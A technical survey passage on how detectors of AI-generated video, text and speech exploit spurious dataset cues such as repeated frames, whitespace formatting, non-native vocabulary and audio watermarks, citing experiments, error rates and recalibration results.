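The other three benchmarks don't have a second labelled real collection. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to supply one for GenVideo by adding clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of human-action videos, to GenVideo's real clips, which come from MSR-VTT. Motion-vector statistics separated the two real collections with an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.806 for real versus generated clips. The researchers decided that the combined set couldn't be used to rank detectors fairly. GenVideo distributes MSR-VTT at only 3 frames per second, which may explain much of the separation.

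### How repeated frames misled ReStraV

*AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening* (Internò, Geirhos and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReStraV, a detector with a reported accuracy of 97.17% on the VidProM benchmark. ReStraV uses a pretrained network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Successive frames trace a path, and ReStraV measures how far the path moves at each step and how sharply it turns, because these patterns differ between real and generated videos.

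ReStraV's software samples 24 frames from a two-second window in the middle of a clip. At 30 frames per second the window contains 60 frames, which is more than enough, but at 8 frames per second it contains only 16, so at least eight of the samples must be repeats. The path doesn't move between a frame and its copy, and ReStraV's measurements register this. Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026), in *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, examined four detectors of this general kind and found that such sampling and preprocessing biases accounted for much of their reported performance. For ReStraV, they found that repeats occur in clips slower than 12 frames per second or shorter than two seconds, and that a single feature detecting the repeats was nearly as accurate as the whole detector.

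The real clips in GenVidBench run at 30 frames per second. Five of the generators produce clips long enough to use after the common re-encoding, and the clips from four of them run at 8 to 10 frames per second. On those five generators, ReStraV's AUC was 0.852 with the original files. It fell to 0.601 when Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip at 8 frames per second, which gave the real clips repeated frames too. The real-versus-real baseline under the same conditions was 0.587, so ReStraV had almost no advantage left on this benchmark.

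The re-encoding also changed the image size and discarded most of the real clips' frames, so it might have destroyed useful evidence. A second experiment, which largely settles this question, kept ReStraV's decision threshold fixed and changed only real clips from GenVidBench. ReStraV flagged 3% of them as generated after an ordinary H.264 re-encode and 78% after the same re-encode at 8 frames per second. The clips contained no AI artifacts before or after, so the change in frame rate must have caused the increase in false positives.

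ReStraV may still measure something besides repeats. On AIGVDBench, where most generators run at 16 to 24 frames per second, converting every clip to 8 frames per second raised its AUC from 0.672 to 0.783. The benchmark has only one collection of real videos, so the higher score could reflect either traces of generation or characteristics of that collection.

### Movement and picture quality

Generated videos in the datasets that Michels and colleagues examined also tended to have less movement between frames than the real ones. On a dataset without this difference, all four motion-based detectors performed close to chance, while an existing detector based on spatial frequencies still performed well. In GenVidBench and AIGVDBench, however, the average amount of movement was no better than chance at separating real from generated clips (AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49) once Cakiroglu and colleagues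 had restricted the clips to equal numbers of predicted frames. Matching real and generated clips on movement changed no detector's AUC by more than 0.016.

Picture quality can also mislead a detector. Fang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Lies*, found that real training videos were typically lower in quality than generated ones, so detectors learned to treat high quality as a sign of AI. This shortcut works on other low-quality footage but fails on professional or ultra-high-definition video. To remedy this, they match the quality of real and generated videos, then extend the training set to cover everything from blurry clips to very sharp ones.

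Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VidGuard-R1*, standardised bitrate, resolution, frame rate and subject matter in their own collection of 140,000 videos and called the result free of shortcuts. Matching those properties is sensible, but the claim is probably too strong. For example, the encoder's choice of frame types can still differ between real and generated videos, and few developers would have thought to check it.

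### Real clips from somewhere else

Newsrooms and platforms receive real videos from many sources, so it matters how often a detector flags real footage unlike its training clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips held out from its training benchmark, then used that threshold on real clips from six public collections. The table gives some of the resulting false positive rates on original files. The Vript column represents GenVidBench, whose other real collection gave similar results.

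| Features | Training benchmark | Vript | AIGVDBench | Kinetics-400 | DVF | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | GenVidBench | 4% | 17% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| ReStraV | GenVidBench | 4% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 28% |
| ReStraV | AIGVDBench | 9% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 90% |
| WaveRep, final scores | GenVidBench | 5% | 7% | 3% | 27% | 7% |
| WaveRep, internal features | GenVidBench | 4% | 4% | 15% | 33% | 81% |
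| WaveRep, internal features | AIGVDBench | 10% | 5% | 60% | 48% | 100% |

With every type of feature, the false positive rate was at least 15% on at least one outside collection, and one classifier flagged every MSR-VTT clip as generated. The researchers fitted these classifiers to the detectors' features themselves, so the released detectors might flag different collections. The highest rates also come from GenVideo's version of MSR-VTT, which runs at 3 frames per second instead of the original 25 to 30, so most of the frames that ReStraV samples from it are repeats.

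Processing also explains the 27% in the DVF column. DVF stores its real videos in MPEG-4 Part 2, an older codec. When the researchers re-encoded them in H.264, the classifier based on WaveRep's final scores flagged at most 6% of them. Converting a home video to another format could therefore change the classifier's result without visibly changing the video.

Training and testing the classifiers on identically processed clips lowered the highest rate for WaveRep's final scores to 9%. The highest rate for its internal features fell from 100% to 35%, and ReStraV's fell from 90% to 43%. Every remaining rate of 15% or more for these detectors came from classifiers trained on AIGVDBench, whose real clips come from a single collection that differs sharply from the others. Training on such a narrow sample of real video seems particularly risky, though the size of the problem depends heavily on this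 one benchmark.

### What recalibration restores

One remedy is to choose the threshold using real footage from the place where the detector will operate. Cakiroglu and colleagues set a new threshold on half of the target benchmark's real clips and measured the false positive rate on the other half. The average rate returned to between 4.1% and 6.8% for every detector and pair of benchmarks, as expected when both halves come from the same source. The number of fakes the new thresholds missed is more informative.

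| Features | Fakes caught with the original threshold | Fakes caught after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors | 23% | 9% |
| ReStraV | 39% | 22% |
| CLIP | 40% | 35% |
| WaveRep, final scores | 95% | 93% |
| WaveRep, internal features | 99% | 99% |

Recalibration moves the threshold but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If real and generated clips have similar scores, a stricter threshold that avoids flagging real clips will also miss many generated ones. WaveRep lost little because its scores separated the classes well on the new benchmark.

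The method also needs real videos whose origin is certain, and these tests used between 231 and 3,000 of them. A platform could probably assemble such a sample for ordinary uploads, but it would be much harder for an organisation that receives a few clips of a sudden disaster from strangers.

Adjusting the threshold can't fix some failures. When ReStraV was trained on GenVidBench and tested on AIGVDBench, its threshold was already right for the real clips, where the false positive rate stayed at 5%. But it caught only 22% of the generated clips, compared with 92% on GenVidBench.

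### Why WaveRep is a partial exception

In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) designed WaveRep to rely on artifacts specific to generation and warned that researchers underestimate dataset bias. They put every input through the same codec pipeline. Of the 20 papers on generated video that Cakiroglu and colleagues surveyed, only one other did this in full.

This care seems to have helped. Six sets of features passed the 0.15 screen on GenVidBench, but only WaveRep's two kept their scores when Cakiroglu and colleagues refitted the classifier on AIGVDBench. Those scores also hardly changed when both benchmarks went through the common re-encoding. WaveRep's original training had included two of AIGVDBench's five generators, so AIGVDBench was a somewhat easier test for it than for the others.

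WaveRep's internal features had one of the highest real-versus-real baselines, 0.777, and still separated real from generated clips almost perfectly on both benchmarks. Features can evidently contain a lot of information about which collection a clip came from as well as good evidence that it was generated. But the same features led to the 100% false positive rate on MSR-VTT, so a high AUC on two benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work on a third source.

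Other tests of the released detector are less favourable. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Video as Natural Augmentation*, measured 91.5% accuracy on GenVideo but 56.6% and 53.4% on two other video benchmarks. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, built a test set of 10,000 videos that imitates repeated reposting on social media. They cut each real clip to the length of a fake made from the same source, converted all clips to the same frame rate and removed the metadata, which eliminated most of the easy cues in the file. The best of the 18 detectors they tried, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate.

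At its default threshold, WaveRep wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the real videos but missed 88% of the fakes. Liu and colleagues also repeatedly re-encoded videos, and WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds. Together with the missed fakes, this suggests that compression erases the traces WaveRep needs. A detector that relies on real generation artifacts can therefore still be of little use on a video that people have reposted several times.

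### A generation artifact in the encoding

Not every cue a program reads from the encoding is spurious. In *The Rhythm of Generated Video*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the encoding that comes from the generators themselves.

Most current video generators build a latent and decode it with an autoencoder, as Stable Diffusion does, but their autoencoders compress time as well as space. In CogVideoX and Wan2.2, the decoder turns the first latent frame into one video frame and each later latent frame into four. In LTX-Video, each later latent frame becomes eight. Gan and colleagues proposed that new information mostly enters the video when a new latent frame begins. An encoder such as H.264 uses bits for whatever it can't predict from earlier frames, so it should use more at those points. In camera footage, new information arrives at a fairly steady rate.

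To test this, they generated videos from the first frames of 20 camera clips and encoded the real and generated versions with identical settings. They recorded the number of bits in each frame and calculated how strongly the sequence repeated at the autoencoder's interval:

peak ratio = strength at the expected frequency ÷ median strength at the eight nearest frequencies

A ratio near 1 means no special rhythm. The median ratio was 27–29 for CogVideoX and Wan2.2 and 6.1 for LTX-Video, compared with 1.1–1.4 for the camera clips. The ratio alone separated generated from camera clips with an AUC of 0.84–0.94.

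The researchers then passed the camera clips through each autoencoder without generating anything new. This raised the median peak ratio from 1.4 to 87.0 with CogVideoX's autoencoder, from 1.1 to 12.9 with Wan2.2's and from 1.1 to 10.4 with LTX-Video's. The scenes, clip lengths and encoder settings stayed the same, so the autoencoder must have produced the pulse. Removing the first few frames from Wan2.2's videos shifted the pulse by the expected amount in 85–95% of cases, but the same kind of prediction failed for LTX-Video.

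*VAE Rhythm* (2026) supports the same explanation with a wider range of generators. Passing real clips through an autoencoder created the rhythm, while re-encoding them with matched H.264 settings did not. But at a threshold that 5% of real clips exceeded, the test caught only 34% of clips from the median generator variant, and clips from Gen-2 and Pika had weaker rhythms than real video.

Ordinary video delivery can hide the pulse or create a false one. When Gan and colleagues used B-frames and a kind of bitrate control common in online delivery, the frame-by-frame pulse disappeared in 14 of 15 cases. When they dropped frames from camera clips to match a generator's frame rate, a false peak appeared at every fourth frame.

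Classifiers trained on the bits in each frame can also rely on easier cues. On DeepAction, a collection of human-action clips, two such classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 95%, but a classifier given only the frame's dimensions reached 96%. After Gan and colleagues cropped all the clips to the same size and cut them to 16 frames, the dimensions-only classifier fell to 50% and the two bit-based classifiers to 70–74%, while a detector that examined the decoded pixels had 90.5%.

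The autoencoder experiment also means that the pulse isn't proof that a scene is invented. Authentic footage would presumably pick up the pulse from any restoration or compression tool that uses a similar autoencoder, just as a real caller's voice picks up traces of a neural codec.

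## How much of AI-text detection rests on formatting and style?

Audio and image detectors can look for traces left by a vocoder or an image decoder, but a text detector has only the words and their layout, including line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks. Layout often reflects how a curator collected a document, and pasting the text elsewhere can change it. Wording is harder to judge because a language model's habits of style are real evidence about the model and yet some people write in much the same way.

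### Three kinds of text detector

Stylistic detectors measure features such as average word length, commas per thousand characters or the frequency of phrases like "in conclusion". A simple classifier then weights these measurements and adds them up.

Word-probability methods use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model reads the text as tokens, which here are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each one given those before it. Perplexity summarises these estimates:

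perplexity = exp(average of −log probability per token)

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. These methods treat low perplexity as a sign of AI text, because language models tend to produce likely words. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are refined versions that need no labelled examples for training.

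A fine-tuned detector is a pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, that has been trained further on texts labelled as human or generated. It can learn any difference between the two that survives the conversion into tokens, including accidental differences in layout.

### The double space in human abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific texts. Three of them contained abstracts from arXiv, a public repository of research papers. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files and had a median line length of 76 characters. The generated ones came straight from the models' APIs as unbroken blocks, with a median line length of about 480 characters.

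One of the three collections comes from SemEval-2024, a competition in which teams built detectors for the same data. Every human abstract in the collection contained a double space, compared with 2.0% of the generated ones. A program that checked only for a double space would be right 99% of the time. In the data for a later competition, COLING-2025, double spaces no longer separated human from generated abstracts, but 90.6% of human abstracts contained line breaks, compared with only 26.3% of generated ones.

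Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured such differences with a surface probe, a simple classifier that received 27 features and no information about which words a text contained. The features included sentence length, word length and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. They then normalised the texts by reducing all line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces and replacing curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and ran the probe again. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages the two classes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that gives every text the same label scores 0.333 on balanced data. The last column gives the AUC of the four features that normalisation removes.

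| Collection | Probe, original text | Probe, normalised text | AUC, formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

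On the arXiv collections, the probe beat all three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy first tried, the best of which scored 0.868. Normalisation removed much of the probe's advantage there, but it lowered the score by at most 0.027 on the other seven collections.

### Changing the layout but not the words

Detectors do not always use a cue that is present in the data. In ASVspoof 2017, for example, they made little use of the keypad tone. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore edited the layout of generated texts and checked whether the detectors' classifications changed.

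Their program first strips a text of its formatting. It then imposes the human layout, with line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes that follow the pattern of the human texts in the same collection. A check confirms that every letter and digit is unchanged. Any edit might unsettle a detector, so the researchers also made a placebo version, in which the same program imposes the layout typical of the generated texts. They calculated two measures:

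net reversals = share of correct verdicts reversed by the human layout − share reversed by the placebo

net score shift = average score with the placebo − average score with the human layout

The first covers only the generated texts that the detector originally caught, and the second covers all the generated texts. Suppose a detector scores five generated abstracts and labels any that score 0.50 or higher as AI.

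| Abstract | Original | Human layout | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The detector originally catches A to D. The human layout reverses three of those four verdicts and the placebo reverses one, so the net reversal rate is 75% − 25% = 50%. The average score is 0.64 with the placebo and 0.40 with the human layout, a difference of 0.24.

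Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied this test to three public detectors, none of them trained on these collections. The first was released with HC3, a set of human and ChatGPT answers. The second was OpenAI's detector for its old GPT-2 model. The third, RADAR, was trained against a program that paraphrases text to escape detection. The ranges cover the three arXiv collections.

| Detector | Generated abstracts caught before editing | Net reversals | Net score shift |
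|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

For the HC3 detector, about half of the correct verdicts depended on layout. The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed decisions, but the detailed results show that this is the score shift. Voznyuk and Grabovoy put more weight on the score shift than on reversals, because the few texts that a weak detector catches may have the most machine-like layout, and the edit changes those texts most. RADAR's average score hardly moved, so its 5–18% reversal rate is weak evidence that it relies on formatting.

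In the IDMGSP collection the cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the generated introductions and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, the machine layout should hide generated texts better than the human layout does. It did, reversing 41.8% of correct verdicts, compared with 7.9% for the human layout.

Line breaks could help a generated abstract pass as human, but their absence rarely made the three detectors flag a human author. Imposing the machine layout, which lacked these breaks, on human texts reversed at most 2% of each detector's correct verdicts.

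### Why some networks never saw the line breaks

Whether a fine-tuned detector can learn this shortcut depends on its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa-v3's discards them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both networks on the SemEval abstracts, RoBERTa scored 0.997 on held-out abstracts from the same collection and DeBERTa scored 0.711. RoBERTa looked far better on this benchmark, but only RoBERTa had access to the whitespace that revealed the labels.

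The advantage disappeared on other data. RoBERTa networks trained on the arXiv collections scored 0.333 on four collections without the formatting cue, which means that they gave every text the same label. Normalising the training texts raised the average to 0.652, a large improvement but still a poor result. It also lowered the score by 0.225 on the arXiv collections themselves, where the old score had depended on line breaks.

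The researchers also tried keeping the formatting but giving less weight to training examples that the surface probe classified easily. This failed on the arXiv collections because the probe classified nearly every example easily, which left the network almost nothing to learn from. Normalising the text is simpler and worked better.

### Style that normalisation cannot remove

The human and generated abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT have almost no difference in formatting, yet the probe still scored 0.83–0.94 on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this mainly to a difference in mean word length. Changing the layout can't remove that difference, so they treat it as a legitimate difference of style rather than a fault of the dataset. It may still be a narrow one, because all the generated abstracts came from ChatGPT, and those in GPABench2 from just four prompt templates. A detector could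 therefore learn how one model responded to a few instructions.

Formatting cues may matter much less in other collections. RAID, a benchmark with more than six million generated texts from eleven models, also had some, such as numbered lists in generated recipes. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, its creators estimated in 2024 that these cues had little effect on detection. This is compatible with the results for the ten scientific collections, since normalisation made little difference to seven of them. The size of the problem depends on how the data was assembled, so a result from RAID doesn't show how much formatting matters in another benchmark.

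*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) includes a stylistic baseline that gives a rough idea of how well a detector can perform using only visible features of the text. The baseline counts em dashes, curly quotation marks, Markdown symbols (the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for bold text and headings), formal connectives, polished words such as "utilizing", and leftovers from prompts. Its AUC was 76–82% on the MIRAGE benchmark and 88–91% on the DetectRL benchmark. The full detector, which uses the internal representations of a language model, scored 13–24 points higher on MIRAGE and 9–12 points higher on DetectRL.

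AI text evidently differs from human text in more than punctuation and stock phrases. But the extra signal may still include spurious cues, because internal representations also encode topic, register and anything else that differs between the two classes.

### Dashes, Markdown and the assignment

The em dash is probably the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models overuse it because of the Markdown in their training data. If so, the overuse is a real artifact of generation, but its frequency can depend heavily on the prompt. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, em dashes appeared in 21.3% of the AI posts written with an emotional framing. Without that framing, they appeared in 0.3% of AI posts and 0.8% of the corresponding human posts. A rule that flagged em dashes would have caught some of the emotional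 AI posts, but among posts without that framing it would have flagged human writing at a higher rate than AI writing.

The same benchmark has a cue that comes purely from data cleaning. The cleaning removed user mentions that appeared only in the AI posts, which left a retweet prefix with no username in 10.8% of those posts and in none of the human posts.

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) studied how the assignment affects the verdict in 1,882 Russian documents. In the main comparison, the same model wrote about the same task twice, with only the wording of the instructions changed. Scores fell for three of the four detection methods and rose for the fourth, a language model acting as judge. All the texts in this comparison were AI-generated, so at least some of the methods were responding to differences in style that don't indicate origin.

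Kirichenko also found a case in which removing emphasis markers left the text itself identical, character for character, but changed which parts the preprocessing software treated as headings and which as prose. That change alone flipped the verdict from confidently machine-written to human for every model to which the test applied.

These are research detectors, and there is much less evidence about how commercial products handle formatting. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, removed Markdown, headers and essay prompts from their material as a check. This changed 2.7% of the labels, mostly from AI to non-AI. This small effect can't be attributed to Markdown alone, because they removed all three together. Nobody seems to have published a test of a current commercial detector on texts in which only the dashes or the lists were changed.

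### Predictable wording and non-native writers

A person with a limited vocabulary may write predictably, as a language model does. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the American ones. The 19.8% of TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable (they had lower perplexity) than the rest.

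The two groups differed in age, topic and task as well as native language, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of being a non-native writer. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), also describes a more informative second experiment. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. This drop, despite the AI editing, is strong evidence that the detectors were responding to vocabulary. The reverse test, in which ChatGPT simplified the American essays and the detectors flagged more of them, is weaker evidence because the detectors may have responded to the simpler words or correctly detected ChatGPT's rewriting.

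Later research only partly supports this well-known result. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite pattern, with learners writing less predictable text than native speakers. Essays by learners of Czech had an average entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of 3.48, against 3.19 for native schoolchildren. For the English essays used by Liang and colleagues, the same method gave 2.50 for non-native writers and 2.99 for native ones.

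Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposing effects in learners' writing. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong, so the mistakes apparently have the larger effect. Predictable wording is therefore not a reliable sign of a non-native writer, let alone of an AI.

They also tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, whose maker gave them access. The table compares its false positive rates with the 2023 averages.

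| Detector and essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, English | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Plagramme, the same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech learners and schoolchildren | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Plagramme, advanced Czech learners and older pupils | 0% | 3.5% |

The Czech differences are too small to mean much, since the 3.5% is one essay out of 29. The English gap had shrunk but was still large. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain it, because Plagramme's scores on those essays were almost uncorrelated with entropy. Some other property of the TOEFL essays must have caused the detector's errors, but the study doesn't identify it.

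Formatting can make a detector appear biased against language learners. A detector that the researchers trained themselves flagged 48% of the essays by learners but only 28% of those by native schoolchildren. The schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces and appeared in none of the other datasets. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays, a higher rate than for the learners. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned to associate rare tokens with human authors.

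### Do newer detectors still use predictability?

In the Czech study, entropy correlated only weakly with the scores of each detector, at 0.2 or less on average. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) instead concludes from English data that trained detectors mostly measure the same typicality as word-probability methods. As evidence, it reports that a simple classifier on the internal representations of a frozen network matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. However, two methods can be equally accurate for different reasons, so this comparison alone doesn't show what the classifier uses. The Czech correlations are more direct evidence, but they come from a different language and only three types of detector.

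*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares the same documents before and after correction by a human editor, rather than comparing different groups of writers, so the author and content stay the same. The 135,389 documents, all by non-native authors, came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. If a detector responded only to a text's origin, editing should have made little difference to its output.

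In documents written before ChatGPT, editing reduced the false positive rate of MAGE, a fine-tuned detector, from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. (The paper's tables differ somewhat on the size of these changes but not on their direction.) MAGE's score fell further when the editor had changed more of the text. Most of the word-probability methods gave edited texts higher AI scores, perhaps because editors remove the mistakes that make a learner's writing unpredictable. This fits the Czech results. Paying a human editor may therefore raise a non-native author's AI score on one detector and lower it on another.

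This study's overall false positive rates are weaker evidence. They ranged from 0% to 100%, largely because Park and colleagues applied one fixed threshold to detectors with very different scales. The study also included no AI-generated texts, so a detector could get a low rate by labelling almost every text human.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of them English-language learners. Most detectors were more likely to label the learners' essays as machine-generated. The researchers used regression to separate this effect from those of race, gender, economic status, text length and perplexity. In four detectors, learner status had a statistically significant effect and accounted for more than 5% of the regression's predictions. Adjusting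 for perplexity removes any bias that operates through predictable wording, so these figures may understate the total disadvantage.

Three of those four were also poor detectors, with AUCs of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67 on a separate set of human and AI essays. The fourth had an AUC of 0.81. In the three most accurate detectors, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, learner status accounted for less than 1%. This suggests the worst bias may be concentrated in tools that don't work well for anyone, though 16 detectors are too few to be sure. Pindrop, the detection company that employs Stowe and colleagues, describes the bias as real but specific to each model and advises measuring it before trusting a detector.

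### What commercial detectors do with real essays

The most reassuring evidence comes from admissions essays. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. They counted an essay as AI-generated only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English exam.

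This result is more relevant to present practice than the 2023 figures because it concerns a current product and real essays. However, applicants to a competitive graduate programme probably write better English than most learners, and a looser setting would produce more false positives. GPTZero's maker also provided free access for the study.

By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Given the earlier cycles, most of that gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use. Showing bias against non-native writers therefore requires comparing flag rates on texts known to be human-written, since a higher flag rate alone may reflect more AI use.

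Another commercial detector, Pangram 4, also had very few false positives on older web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593. The comparison doesn't separate native from non-native authors, but it shows that judging commercial detectors by the results of open ones can be misleading.

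A detector that rarely flags unaided human writing can still flag the work of people who use AI to improve their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light editing by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten, so some of these flags are correct by GPTZero's definition. But a flag doesn't distinguish a student who asked a chatbot for an essay from one who wrote it in Mandarin and had it translated.

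## What happens when a watermark becomes the cue?

Silences, JPEG traces and line breaks got into training data by accident, but companies add watermarks on purpose so that others can recognise their output. A developer who collects this output to train a detector also collects the watermarks. If none of the human recordings has one, the detector can learn to classify watermarked recordings as fake.

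Such data is getting harder to avoid. Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open-source speech synthesiser, adds a watermark called PerTh to every clip by default. Google's SynthID watermark was in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for its images in May and for supported audio in July, then extended the work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

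*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners on such tools. When several companies share a watermark, testing a detector on a generator it hasn't seen may not reveal that the detector relies on the watermark, because the new generator's output can have the same one.

*AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes how watermarking is meant to work, with a watermark on every AI-generated image and on no other image. This is ideal for a program that checks for the watermark, but it makes the images extremely unbalanced training data for a detector, because the watermark alone separates the two classes.

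### Reading a watermark and learning one

Many imperceptible watermarks use two networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to the sound or picture that represent a string of bits, and a decoder recovers the bits. The encoder in *SynthID-Image* (2025) works on finished images, while other methods build the watermark into the generation process. The checking software compares the recovered bits with the expected ones and reports a watermark if few enough differ.

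Suppose a watermark has 16 bits, and decoding an unmarked recording gives 16 random bits. All 16 would match by chance in one recording in 65,536. If up to two wrong bits are allowed, the chance rises to 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that watermark checks can often guarantee a low false positive rate in this way because they test for a deliberately embedded pattern, whereas the traces a detector uses may also occur in human content.

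A detector that learns to use the watermark as a cue during training has no such guarantee. It reacts to the disturbance that the encoder leaves, but it has neither the expected bits nor a threshold designed for them.

### Training with and without the watermark

Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019 with identical settings. The control used the original recordings. For the other detector, they added the PerTh watermark to every synthetic training recording but not to the human speech. They trimmed opening and closing silences, the cue that Müller's earlier study had identified, and tested both detectors on 71,237 recordings. The table gives average equal error rates (EERs) over three training runs.

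| Human test speech | Synthetic test speech | Control | Trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Watermarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Unmarked | Unmarked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Watermarked | Unmarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Watermarked | Watermarked | 12.9% | 17.4% |

In the first row, which has the same imbalance as the training data, the watermark-trained detector looks almost perfect. A developer who tested it on fresh Chatterbox clips would see this result. When no clips were watermarked, its EER was more than twice the control's. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 80% of the unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the control.

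When only the human speech had the watermark, the EER was 74.6%, far worse than chance, because human recordings now tended to score higher than fakes. At the same fixed threshold, the detector flagged 58% of the human recordings, compared with 0.3% for the control. The control also missed many fakes, which shows that its low rate is partly due to a threshold that favoured the verdict "human". But the watermark-trained detector missed even more unmarked fakes at that threshold, so the threshold doesn't explain why it flagged so much human speech.

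The EER in the last row is low because it is calculated with a new, higher threshold suited to watermarked speech. At the old threshold, the false positive rate was still 58%, so a bank that kept that threshold would reject more than half of the customers whose voices had the watermark.

The control's EER varied too. It was lowest when only the fakes had the watermark and highest when only the human speech did, so PerTh may make speech slightly more likely to be classified as fake, even by a detector trained without it. But the differences are only about three points each way and vary between training runs, so they could be chance. They are also far too small to explain the watermark-trained detector's rise from 31.2% to 74.6%.

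The shortcut also made the detector worse on ordinary recordings from other datasets. Its EER was 23.0% on ASVspoof 2021 and 27.4% on In-the-Wild, against 14.3% and 18.7% for the control. Two other kinds of network, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, behaved similarly. After training on watermarked fakes, they had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% when the fakes were watermarked, about 20–22% when nothing was watermarked, and 80.3% and 67.0% when only the human speech was watermarked. Their controls stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

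This experiment shows that the shortcut can arise, but it uses the most extreme imbalance possible. Real training sets probably include many fakes without watermarks, which should weaken the association.

### A commercial detector

Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface. They built a collection called WASP in which each recording, human or synthetic, appears both without a watermark and with each of several watermarks. The versions differ only in the watermark, so any change in the detector's score must come from it. These are the results for 100 clips of genuine English speech:

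| Watermark added to human speech | False positives | Average score (100 = certainly fake) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.8 |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3 |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0 |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1 |
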